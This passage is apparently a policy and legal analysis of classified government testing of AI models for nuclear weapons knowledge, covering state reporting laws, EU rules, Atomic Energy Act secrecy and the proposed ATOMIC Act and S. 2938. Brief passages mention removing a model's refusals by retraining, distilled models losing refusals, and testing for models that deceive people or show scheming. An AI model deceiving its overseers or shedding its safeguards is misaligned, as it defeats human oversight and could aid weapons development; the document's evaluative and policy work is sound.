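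The Forum has since taken a different approach. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where Lackner works. The participants concentrated on the security of nuclear materials and sites instead of weapons, to avoid depending on classified information. The Forum now hopes to design tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Such tests would suit companies without staff who hold security clearances, but would make little use of what NNSA knows.

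Adopting the method may also be harder than Anthropic's spokesperson suggested. Another company could probably run the finished software on its own traffic, but its users may ask different questions, and it would need NNSA's staff to check a new set of labels. A developer that publishes its model's weights could not make anyone run the classifier. The indicators will need updating as models improve. It is unclear whether NNSA still updates them even for Anthropic, because there is no public confirmation that their joint work continued after the government's dispute with the company in February 2026.

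## Reporting and audit duties when the findings are secret

Three states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report on catastrophic risks from their models, including the risk that a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon. The European Union has similar rules. A developer that learns something alarming from a classified test may therefore be required both to report it and to keep it secret. The laws mostly deal with this conflict by letting the developer redact what it publishes. Redaction works fairly well for documents, but less well for audits and for access to the model itself.

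### What developers have to disclose

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text. The law covers "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists a few ways this could happen, including "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

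A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, and how it uses outside evaluators. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

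New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the state's RAISE Act into line with California's law from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the January version of the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), the quarterly summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can also make rules that require further reports.

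Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The law copies much of California's and adds a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires one.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must assess nuclear risk, among others, and are expected to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the European market.

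| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | Safety plans and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Who gets reports that are not public | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | AI Office |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with federal or state law | Same as California | Same as California | In the model report to the AI Office, only those that national security laws binding the developer require |
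| Clause that yields to federal contracts or federal law | Yes | No | No | Not applicable |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Code calls for outside evaluators |

All three state laws exclude the risk from information a model gives out if people can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Their nuclear provisions therefore mainly cover answers that go beyond the public record, which are also the answers most likely to be Restricted Data. The two categories don't match exactly, because a leaked bomb design on a public website falls outside the state laws but is still Restricted Data. A new combination of public facts, like the one in Howard Morland's article, probably falls within both.

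Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A bad test result alone doesn't qualify, because the definition requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Lending a model to someone for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give NNSA an unreleased model without publishing a report first.

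The report that accompanies a model's release only has to summarize assessments the developer made under its own safety plan. If the plan relies on a government test of the model's nuclear weapons knowledge, the developer must summarize the result. A developer that informally accepted an NNSA test could argue that the test is outside its plan. That argument would be weak if the plan had no other serious way of assessing nuclear risk, since the plan has to address nuclear weapons.

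### What a developer can redact

The state laws clearly allow a developer to redact Restricted Data, both for national security and because federal law protects it. The "public safety" ground also lets a developer withhold an alarming answer that nobody has classified, such as one that an uncleared tester could not check. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

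The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but without approved storage it cannot lawfully keep a transcript that contains Restricted Data. If NNSA holds the only copy, the developer arguably has nothing to keep. A sensible developer would ask NNSA to agree in writing to preserve the record for at least five years, though this isn't quite what the state laws require.

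The redaction rules refer to documents that a developer publishes. The quarterly summaries go privately to state officials, and none of the three laws expressly allows redactions in them. California lets only staff with a "specific need to know" see the summaries, but those staff lack the access authorization that the Atomic Energy Act requires. This probably matters little in practice, since a summary can leave out the technical content.

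California's law also does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If an agency's contract forbade the developer to reveal that a test took place, the developer would not have to mention the agency in its California report. The two parties therefore have some power to choose how much of the law applies to them. It is unclear whether a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI counts as such a contract. New York and Illinois have no such clause, so a promise of confidentiality would be a weaker excuse for withholding information there than a federal law would be.

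### Whether auditors and regulators can see Restricted Data

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect national security, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions suit trade secrets, but they don't make it lawful to show the auditor Restricted Data, because only the federal government can authorize that. The Illinois law has no exception for classified material, so a literal reading could require a developer to show an auditor material that federal law forbids it to share. Federal law would prevail, and a court would probably interpret "reasonably necessary" to avoid the conflict.

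The auditor may not need to see the secrets, because the audit covers whether the developer followed the law's rules on plans, reports and redactions, not whether the model is safe. If the developer has written that a federal agency tested its model for nuclear risk, the auditor can check the agreement, the dates, the model version and the agency's unclassified letter. Checking whether a redaction was necessary is harder, because the auditor would have to know what the developer removed. NNSA could confirm in writing that the redaction was necessary, but the auditor would then be relying on the agency that asked for it.

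An audit firm could employ people with the right clearance, but NNSA would still have to accept that they needed this particular information for their work. Officials would also have to review the audit report before the developer published it, and they would have to do so quickly, because the developer has only 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy. The developer sends state officials the redacted copy too, so they see no more of the secret information than the public does.

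A European regulator is even less likely to see Restricted Data. Section 144 allows sharing only with nations and defence organizations, and only for listed purposes, which don't include supervising AI companies. The Code avoids a direct conflict because it accepts redactions that a developer's own national security law requires. The AI Office can ask for more information and evaluate models itself, but it cannot authorize an American company to disclose Restricted Data in violation of American law.

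The Code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level question the model and read its replies. Those at the middle level get a limited view of the model's internal workings, and those at the highest get full access and can retrain it. Deeper access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss.

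Charnock and colleagues expect confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and staff screening to deal with most of the security risks. This is plausible for company secrets, but signing a confidentiality agreement does not authorize an evaluator to receive Restricted Data. Deep access could also create a new problem, because an evaluator who can retrain a model can remove its refusals and obtain answers the developer has tried to suppress.

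### Whether the Atomic Energy Act overrides the state laws

Zhang and Henderson argue that states may have no power to regulate nuclear information. They rely on field pre-emption, the doctrine that Congress can reserve a whole subject for the federal government, so that state rules on it are invalid even if they don't contradict federal ones. The Atomic Energy Act already controls the communication of nuclear weapons information, and they write that it has no savings clause, a provision that preserves state law.

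Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have made developers liable if a model produced new or non-public weapons information that led directly to mass casualties. The Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data is meant to prevent a very similar harm.

The Act's savings clause, section 274(k), provides that nothing in section 274 affects the states' authority to regulate activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". But section 274 divides responsibility for nuclear materials between the federal and state governments, so the clause gives states only indirect support on secrecy.

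The Supreme Court has also allowed some state-law claims involving nuclear safety, even though it treats the subject as a field pre-empted by federal law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), it let a nuclear worker sue under state law over alleged retaliation for reporting safety problems. These cases cast some doubt on the pre-emption argument, even against a liability law like SB 1047. But both concerned radiation safety. States have never decided who may learn how a nuclear weapon works, so the federal claim to sole control is stronger for secrecy.

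If a state requires only a safety plan and a redacted summary of test results, a developer can obey both the state law and the Act. The plan describes the company's procedures, and the summary omits whatever federal law protects. The state does not decide what is secret, who may see it or whether the company may release the model. Even if Congress has reserved control of Restricted Data for the federal government, such a law barely affects that control. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are close to this example, so the pre-emption argument against them seems weak.

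The argument against these state laws becomes stronger when a state tries to enforce them. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. If a developer wrote that its model posed no nuclear risk and the state's attorney general sued, the court might have to decide what information about nuclear weapons the model could provide. The attorney general would have no right to see the best evidence, and the Energy Department would have good reason to object to a trial on the subject. A New York rule requiring details of nuclear-related model tests would also be easier to challenge than the statute.

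A developer that won such a challenge would gain little, because the California and New York laws are severable. A court could strike out their application to nuclear information and leave the duties on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks in place. The Trump administration's general effort to limit state regulation of AI is probably the larger threat to these laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine mentions it as a possible source of conflict for both.

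### A classified finding about an unreleased model

Suppose NNSA tests an unreleased model inside a classified environment and finds that it gives dangerous help with nuclear weapons. One of the developer's engineers, who holds an access authorization, attended the test. What she can pass on depends almost entirely on what NNSA agrees in writing to release, because even the conclusion, without any details, may be classified. Assume NNSA releases one sentence: the model needs stronger safeguards on nuclear weapons before anyone outside the company uses it.

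She can give that sentence to her uncleared colleagues, and it is enough for them to train the model to refuse the whole subject and to filter it more strictly. They should not try to reproduce the finding. She also has to avoid hints. If a colleague reads out a list of ten topics and she objects to only one, she has told him roughly what NNSA found.

Directors have no special right to the details, even though they are responsible for the company. Even a director with an access authorization would still need a work-related reason to hear more. The board can decide whether to release the model without knowing the physics, as long as it knows how serious NNSA thinks the problem is, whether better safeguards would satisfy NNSA, and how long another test would take. The developer should ask NNSA to release this information along with the verdict.

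An Illinois auditor in 2028 could see the released sentence, the company's record of its response, and proof that NNSA tested the new version. Those would be enough to judge whether the company followed its own plan.

California's requirements depend on how the company uses the model. If evaluators are the only outsiders with access, the company has not deployed the model and does not have to publish a report. If its own staff use the model, the company may have to mention the finding in its next quarterly summary. It could argue that it doesn't have to, because NNSA assessed what the model knows, not the risk from internal use. A cautious company would still report the finding, in a sentence NNSA had approved, because a careless employee or a thief could misuse an internal model. From January 2027, the same applies in New York.

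The EU's model report is due only when the company puts the model on the European market. If the company fixes the problem first, it can report that a US agency tested the model and that US law prevents it from giving the details.

The finding also affects who may use the model. Before the test, the developer could lend a version without refusals to a European evaluator and honestly say that it knew of no secrets in it. After the test, the developer has been warned that the model's answers are dangerous. If those answers contain Restricted Data, lending that version might qualify as communicating the data, and the warning would count against the developer. The developer should ask NNSA before giving this version to outside evaluators, or should offer them one that blocks nuclear subjects, although they could not use that one to check the risk NNSA found.

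The company can delay the release, keep the weights private, limit the model to selected customers, retrain it or cancel it without telling the public why, because none of the three state laws requires an explanation. But if it materially changes its safety plan in response to the findings, for example by adding a new nuclear threshold, it must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days. It can redact the justification, but the change may attract attention.

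The company cannot mislead people. It could truthfully say "We have postponed the model for further safety work", but "Our tests found no nuclear risk" could be misleading even if the company's own unclassified tests found none, because the company knows of a test that did. If a journalist asks about nuclear testing, the best answer is the one the company gives about every model, whatever the result.

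If managers decide to release the model despite the warning, the engineer has some protection. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. But these laws restrain her employer and don't allow her to give Restricted Data to a state official, so section 227 could still apply to her. She would do better to take the details to a federal official who is authorized to receive them. She would also need to keep the details out of the company's anonymous reporting system, because large developers must share those reports with officers and directors every quarter.

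### Executive Order 14409 and the argument over secret verdicts

The federal government now has a more formal system for classified testing of AI models on cyberattacks than it has announced for nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for deciding which models the process covers.

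The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

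The order does not mention nuclear weapons or name the Energy Department. Its rules on sharing would also be hard to apply to nuclear findings, because officials have wide discretion over what to tell a developer about cyberattacks but much less over Restricted Data. A nuclear version could still copy the order's promise of confidentiality for the developer, its time limit, and its rule that one official is responsible for the decision.

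The administration apparently decided to keep even the testing framework secret. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an Axios report from August that the government would not publish the framework. The public would not learn which companies it covers, what criteria the testers use or who gets early access to the models.

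Londoño argues that keeping the whole process secret defeats the purpose of testing, which is to give people a reason other than the developer's word to trust a model. If the government approves a model, outsiders may suspect favouritism, and if it blocks one, they may suspect a political grudge. They also cannot tell whether the testers were competent. He accepts that some details should remain classified, but wants narrow restrictions that cover only those details.

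The case for secrecy is stronger than this suggests. A published test result could show attackers which model to use or steal. A published threshold would let a developer train a model to score just below it. Companies take part voluntarily, and they may stop if every bad result becomes news. A secret test can also still make a model safer. Londoño therefore goes too far when he concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

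But these arguments support hiding the questions, the scores and perhaps a bad verdict until the developer has fixed the problem. They don't support hiding the general criteria or which kinds of company the government tests. The Act provides a stronger reason for secrecy in the nuclear field, but only for the technical content. It does not make the testing agency's name or the date of a test Restricted Data.

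CAISI's decision to stop publishing its research is harder to defend on these grounds, because the center leads on unclassified work. The decision did not come from Executive Order 14409, which contains no instruction to CAISI to stop publishing and mentions the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, only as someone to consult. Because of the decision, outsiders can no longer compare a developer's unclassified claims with the government's unclassified results, which would have given them some help in judging how much weight to give the secret ones.

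### What an unclassified statement could contain

An agency can tell the public a good deal about a nuclear test without revealing anything about weapons. A useful statement could be as short as this invented example:

> From May 3 to May 14, NNSA staff and experts from two national laboratories tested version 4.2 of the model, the version now on sale, with and without its safeguards. They assessed the help it could give a physics graduate and a government laboratory in designing nuclear weapons and producing nuclear material. They did not assess help with attacks on power stations. NNSA does not object to the release of version 4.2 with its current safeguards. NNSA is withholding the questions, replies and scores because they contain Restricted Data or could reveal it.

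The version number identifies the model the result applies to. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file NNSA tested, so an auditor could confirm that the company is selling the same file. Readers also need to know whether the result depends on the model's safeguards.

Readers can learn from the scope what the verdict does not cover, and from the dates how long the testers had. Listing the omissions is easy and probably reveals very little if NNSA describes them broadly.

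The verdict in the example is a decision about release, not a measurement of knowledge. NNSA could choose from a fixed list: no objection, no objection with certain safeguards, objection, or no conclusion. These verdicts reveal less than scores do, but they give customers and regulators the information they most need. The list should include "no conclusion" because testers sometimes run out of time, and they should not have to give false reassurance or raise an objection they cannot support.

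A company that withholds information should explain why and say who made the decision. Restricted Data, other classified information and trade secrets are different grounds for withholding, and a single phrase such as "for security reasons" could let a company hide an embarrassing result behind a national security claim that no official had made. If NNSA asked for one redaction and the company chose another, the company should say which was which.

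NNSA can also reveal a result by declining to comment. If it issued statements for nine of a company's models and refused to comment on the tenth, most readers would guess that the tenth had failed. The simplest remedy is to issue a statement whenever a company releases a model that NNSA has tested, and at no other time. A failed model that was never released would then need no statement, and a delayed release would not reveal a failure because it could have many ordinary causes. The difficult case is when a company releases a model over NNSA's objection. Publishing the objection would warn customers but also advertise the model to anyone who wanted a bomb, so NNSA would probably first ask the company to withdraw the model.

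NNSA and the developer should agree on the form of the statement and the list of possible verdicts before the test begins. Officials could then review the wording in advance, which would save time. After a bad result, the developer has a reason to want softer language, and NNSA has some reason to agree because it depends on the developer's cooperation for its next test.

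## Proposals to change who tests and under what rules

Developers submit their models to NNSA for nuclear testing voluntarily. Two bills in Congress would require large developers to take part in tests by the Energy Department. The ATOMIC Act (AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act) deals with nuclear risk, and S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, deals with dangerous AI in general. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants outside assessors for the government's classified cyber tests of AI models, an approach that might also work for nuclear tests.

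| Proposal | Is testing required? | Who would hold the secret material? | What would developers hand over? | What would become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC Act | Apparently, for the largest developers | The Energy Department's laboratories | Secure access and technical information | Not specified in the sponsors' summary; reports go to Congress |
| S. 2938 | Yes, with daily fines | The Energy Department and perhaps outside assessors | Code, training data, weights and other details, on request | Not specified; yearly plans go to Congress |
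| Zhang and Henderson | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Thresholds and guidance |
| Federation of American Scientists | No | Government agencies and federally funded research centres | Early access to the model, as now | Criteria for choosing "trusted partners", but not the benchmarks |

### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026) on July 27. It would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. According to the sponsors' summary, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass safeguards, deceive people or act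 unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The program would also develop containment plans, ways to reduce the risks, and technical standards.

According to Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes generating technical help likely to serve someone unlawfully developing, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The other entries cover generating Restricted Data, interference by terrorists or foreign adversaries, "scheming behavior" related to weapons or stockpiles, and loss of control over weapons, material or facilities. The laboratories would therefore study how a model behaves as well as what it knows.

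Listing dangerous help and Restricted Data separately makes sense, because a model can give dangerous help using only published facts. But if NNSA told a developer that a particular answer counted as "generation of restricted data", it would reveal that the answer was secret. NNSA could avoid this by reporting only the total number of incidents of all kinds.

The same entry could affect the unsettled question of whether a model's output can be Restricted Data. If Congress passed the bill, the government could argue that Congress thinks such output can be. That would help somewhat, but a definition written for a testing programme is weaker support than an amendment to section 11(y) of the Atomic Energy Act. Neither the sponsors' summary nor Deseret News mentions such an amendment.

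The summary states that covered developers "would provide" access and information, while KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a local radio report, says that they "would be required" to. Neither account mentions a penalty for refusing. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill was about research and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. The bill therefore seems to require developers to take part in tests without letting NNSA block releases, although Deseret News describes the tests as taking place before public deployment.

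According to the summary, the bill covers only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that heavy use of computing power can also qualify a developer, which could matter to a company that trains a very large model on a smaller budget. The newspaper gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second", probably by mistake, since S. 2938 and California's law use the same number for the total operations in training.

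"Secure access" could mean a copy of the model's weights inside a classified environment or only a connection to the developer's own computers. A connection would be enough for unclassified questions, but NNSA could not use it for prompts containing Restricted Data. The bill would protect trade secrets, which should make developers more willing to hand over a copy.

The department would report to Congress within a year on the trends, capabilities and risks it had observed, and on whether Congress should pass more laws. It would then send yearly updates until the programme ended after seven years. The summary doesn't cover how the reports would treat Restricted Data. Unless the bill changed the Atomic Energy Act, officials would have to put any such data in a classified annex or leave it out.

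The bill has made little visible progress. In July, ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. AIP's tracker on its *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026) page lists no action other than the bill's introduction.

Congress could also pass the ATOMIC Act as part of the annual defence bill. But the House passed its version of the defence bill on July 22, five days before Maloy and Jacobs introduced the ATOMIC Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December, House and Senate leaders were close to releasing a final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names three bills on chip exports that they had agreed to attach and does not mention the ATOMIC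 Act. This is only weak evidence that negotiators left it out, because the article is about chips. If Congress does not pass the ATOMIC Act in some form before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The bill faces the same January deadline.

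The bill covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A developer's duties can start when it takes steps to begin training, before a model exists to test. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but the new definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

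The bill would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme and, on request, to provide a system's code, training data, weights and software, along with details of its design and training. Nobody could deploy a covered system, including through an open-weight release, without meeting these duties. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A rich developer might be able to pay that, but the fine could be higher because the bill sets no maximum.

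The bill would require developers to participate in testing, but it sets no standard for an acceptable result and doesn't allow the Secretary to block a release because of how a model performs. It also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so it is unclear whether a developer could release a model that is still waiting to be tested.

S. 2938 does not mention Restricted Data or nuclear weapons, though its broader language on "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorists would probably cover nuclear risk. The programme must offer classified testing and give each participant a formal report that "clearly identifies" the risks and safety measures. But the bill does not give a developer's staff access authorizations, so officials would have to leave Restricted Data out of any report meant for uncleared engineers, which might keep the report from identifying nuclear risks clearly.

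The bill also does little to protect the developer's secrets. It has no rule on how the department must protect the weights or when it must destroy its copy. The ATOMIC Act is the easier of the two bills for a developer to accept because it covers a narrower subject and promises protections.

S. 2938 deals better with the problem of relying on one agency's judgement. It requires the department to arrange, "to the extent feasible," classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind model evaluations". The bill does not define blind evaluations, but presumably the testers would not know whose model they were testing. That would be a useful precaution when a laboratory is also a customer of the company whose model it is testing.

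### Thresholds that do not reveal secrets

Zhang and Henderson want officials to state when a model raises questions about nuclear secrets and to explain how developers should evaluate models for this risk. They give priority to open-weight models and to systems that can do scientific research on their own.

Another proposal would give smaller developers a clear way to get a government evaluation. Private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but a start-up may not know whom to call. A public contact point would help, though NNSA's experts could not give every start-up a full test. The Department of Energy might offer most small developers a short automated test and reserve its experts for models with unusually strong scientific abilities.

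If officials published a threshold under which a model becomes a concern once it can explain a particular step in weapon design, they would reveal that the step matters. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training reveals nothing about weapons, but it is a crude measure of a model's knowledge of them, because a small model trained on a leaked document could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels.

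Officials could partly solve this by publishing the conditions under which a developer should contact them and keeping the standard for judging the model secret. The conditions could combine the amount of training, a score on a public physics test, and any specific answer about weapon design that an uncleared expert could not find in open sources. The Code of Federal Regulations already lists detailed weapon designs as information presumed secret, so conditions based on that list would reveal little.

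Guidance could also cover what a tester should do with a worrying answer. At a minimum, it should explain where to store the file, whom to contact, how to do so without describing the answer in ordinary email, and how soon to expect a reply. The department could make the guidance more useful by stating how likely a file must be to contain Restricted Data before the duties in Part 1045 apply.

### A safe harbour for testers

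A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they follow set steps. For testing AI models on nuclear weapons knowledge, it could cover testers who stop as soon as they get a suspicious answer, secure the record, tell the department and follow its instructions. It should not cover someone who asks the model for more detail after such an answer or publishes it. A very broad safe harbour would encourage amateurs to search for nuclear secrets as long as they reported what they found.

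Testers who report answers privately to the government are already at low risk under section 224, because they have little reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States. The proposed protection would mainly make them more certain of this. It would matter more under section 227, where good motives are no defence.

The Energy Department could promise not to refer such cases for prosecution. But only the Attorney General can bring them, so the promise would offer much more protection if the Justice Department joined it. The next administration could change even a joint promise, so lasting protection would require amending the Atomic Energy Act.

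### Outside assessors for classified tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticizes Executive Order 14409, on classified cyber testing, for having the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to catch a mistake.

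She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres do long-term research for government agencies and are often managed by a university or nonprofit. They already have secure premises and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

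Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organizations that get early access to new models. This would let outsiders judge who was eligible without seeing the classified benchmarks.

The proposal would be harder to apply to tests of AI models' nuclear weapons knowledge. NNSA's weapons laboratories are federally funded research centres, but NNSA oversees them, so they could not review its tests as outsiders.

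The centres Liu names are more independent of NNSA, but she chose them for their work on AI and cybersecurity. Even without expertise in nuclear weapons, they could check much of a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, such as whether testers tried hard enough to get past refusals, whether different graders agreed, and whether the conclusion followed from the scores. Section 143 of the Atomic Energy Act might allow them, as Defense Department contractors, to receive any Restricted Data they needed. An arrangement like this seems worth trying because it would add an outside check without requiring the assessors to redo the physics.

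The ATOMIC Act would give NNSA more power. NNSA would run the tests, help develop the standards and supply the findings Congress would use to decide whether more legislation was needed. Its role would be mainly advisory, since it apparently could not veto a model's release, but its advice would be hard for anyone to challenge. Congress could make challenges easier by adding an outside assessor to the bill.

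### Delay and foreign models

Required tests could create a queue. Seven models came out in ten days in November 2026, and one team of NNSA experts spending 30 days on each would need seven months to test them all. NNSA could give minor updates only an automated test. A law should also specify whether a developer may release its model if NNSA misses a deadline. Allowing release would give NNSA a reason to hurry, but if release is forbidden, a shortage of experts could hold back products that have nothing to do with weapons.

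Foreign open-weight models are a more serious problem. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a November report in which the Republican chairmen of two House committees found that American companies were increasingly using Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and competitive. Airbnb uses models from Alibaba for customer support, and Anysphere built its flagship coding model on one from Moonshot AI.

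As written, S. 2938 would cover a foreign developer that offers a large enough model in the United States, but an American agency would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The bill would have more effect on an American company that "substantially modifies" a foreign model. That company could hand over its own weights and code, but it probably could not supply the original training data.

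Caprio responded to this problem by saying that many smaller models learn from the large American ones, so testing the large ones would in effect test the others. He was referring to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. But tests of the original may miss risks in a distilled model, which may lack the original's refusals. Its developer may also have added other training data, including texts on nuclear subjects. The House chairmen allege only that distillation helped some Chinese developers move faster, not that those developers used no other training data.

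NNSA can test a foreign developer's open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download the weights. The ATOMIC Act's programme could include such models even if their developers were not covered. Acting on a bad result would be harder, because NNSA could not make the developer fix the model or remove the copies. The House chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems, but this would not stop someone who wanted to build a bomb from downloading such a model at home.

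### Whether to keep restricting information

Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information is still the right tool. Morland and Phillips combined public facts without AI. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can get models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus more on "downstream interventions", which act on what people do with the knowledge. They don't specify any, but guarding plutonium, controlling enrichment equipment and watching for suspicious purchases would fit.

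Their doubt is reasonable, most clearly for groups that cannot make their own nuclear material. Governments that can make it are harder to stop at later stages, so secrecy may still help by slowing them down and giving others time to respond. It is also hard to know, without testing models against Restricted Data, how far they have already undermined secrecy. Even someone who wants to abandon the restrictions should therefore want NNSA to run the tests.

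Downstream controls are worth having because they work against a bomb-maker who learned from a library as well as one who learned from a model. A government could strengthen them while still asking developers of closed models to filter dangerous answers. Trying to suppress an answer that several open-weight models already give is much less useful, and the department could consider declassifying it. But declassifying the answer would confirm that it was right, so officials might prefer to leave it classified and spend little effort on enforcement.

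### What needs a new law

The Energy Department could make several changes without Congress. It could publish a contact point, instructions for handling suspicious answers, and its view of when Part 1045 applies to a model's output. It could agree with developers on standard terms for protecting and destroying copies of weights, and ask outside experts to check its methods. It could also tell its classification reviewers how to treat scores and verdicts, so that they don't have to work this out again after each test.

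Some changes would need a new regulation but not a new law. The department could amend Part 1045 to let a senior classification official decide routine cases from AI tests instead of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. This would be much faster. But the Secretary's personal decision protects private authors, so the department should keep it when the author objects.

NNSA probably doesn't need new authority to test models for nuclear risk, but Congress has restricted its spending on AI. AGORA's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the National Nuclear Security Administration* covers the restriction, section 3117 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Under that section, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, NNSA may use its AI funds only to support its "nuclear security missions". Testing whether a model could help someone build a bomb fits that phrase well, but testing for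 the other dangers in S. 2938, such as harm to labour markets, does not.

The text in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* also allows NNSA's laboratories to support a lasting national security AI programme outside the Energy Department, if the customer pays the full cost and the work does not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission. CAISI might pay the laboratories to test AI models' nuclear weapons knowledge this way, but it could not afford many tests on $10 million a year.

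It would take an act of Congress to require every large developer to submit its models for testing, to fine those that refuse, or to amend the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. The Energy Secretary may already be able to subpoena a developer suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets, but a subpoena is a poor substitute for routine testing before release. A new law would also be the surest way to settle whether "data" includes model weights, because a court need not accept the Energy Department's reading. Congress could add AI testing to the purposes for which section 144 allows the government to share Restricted Data with allies. It could also specify how far federal secrecy rules override state reporting laws.

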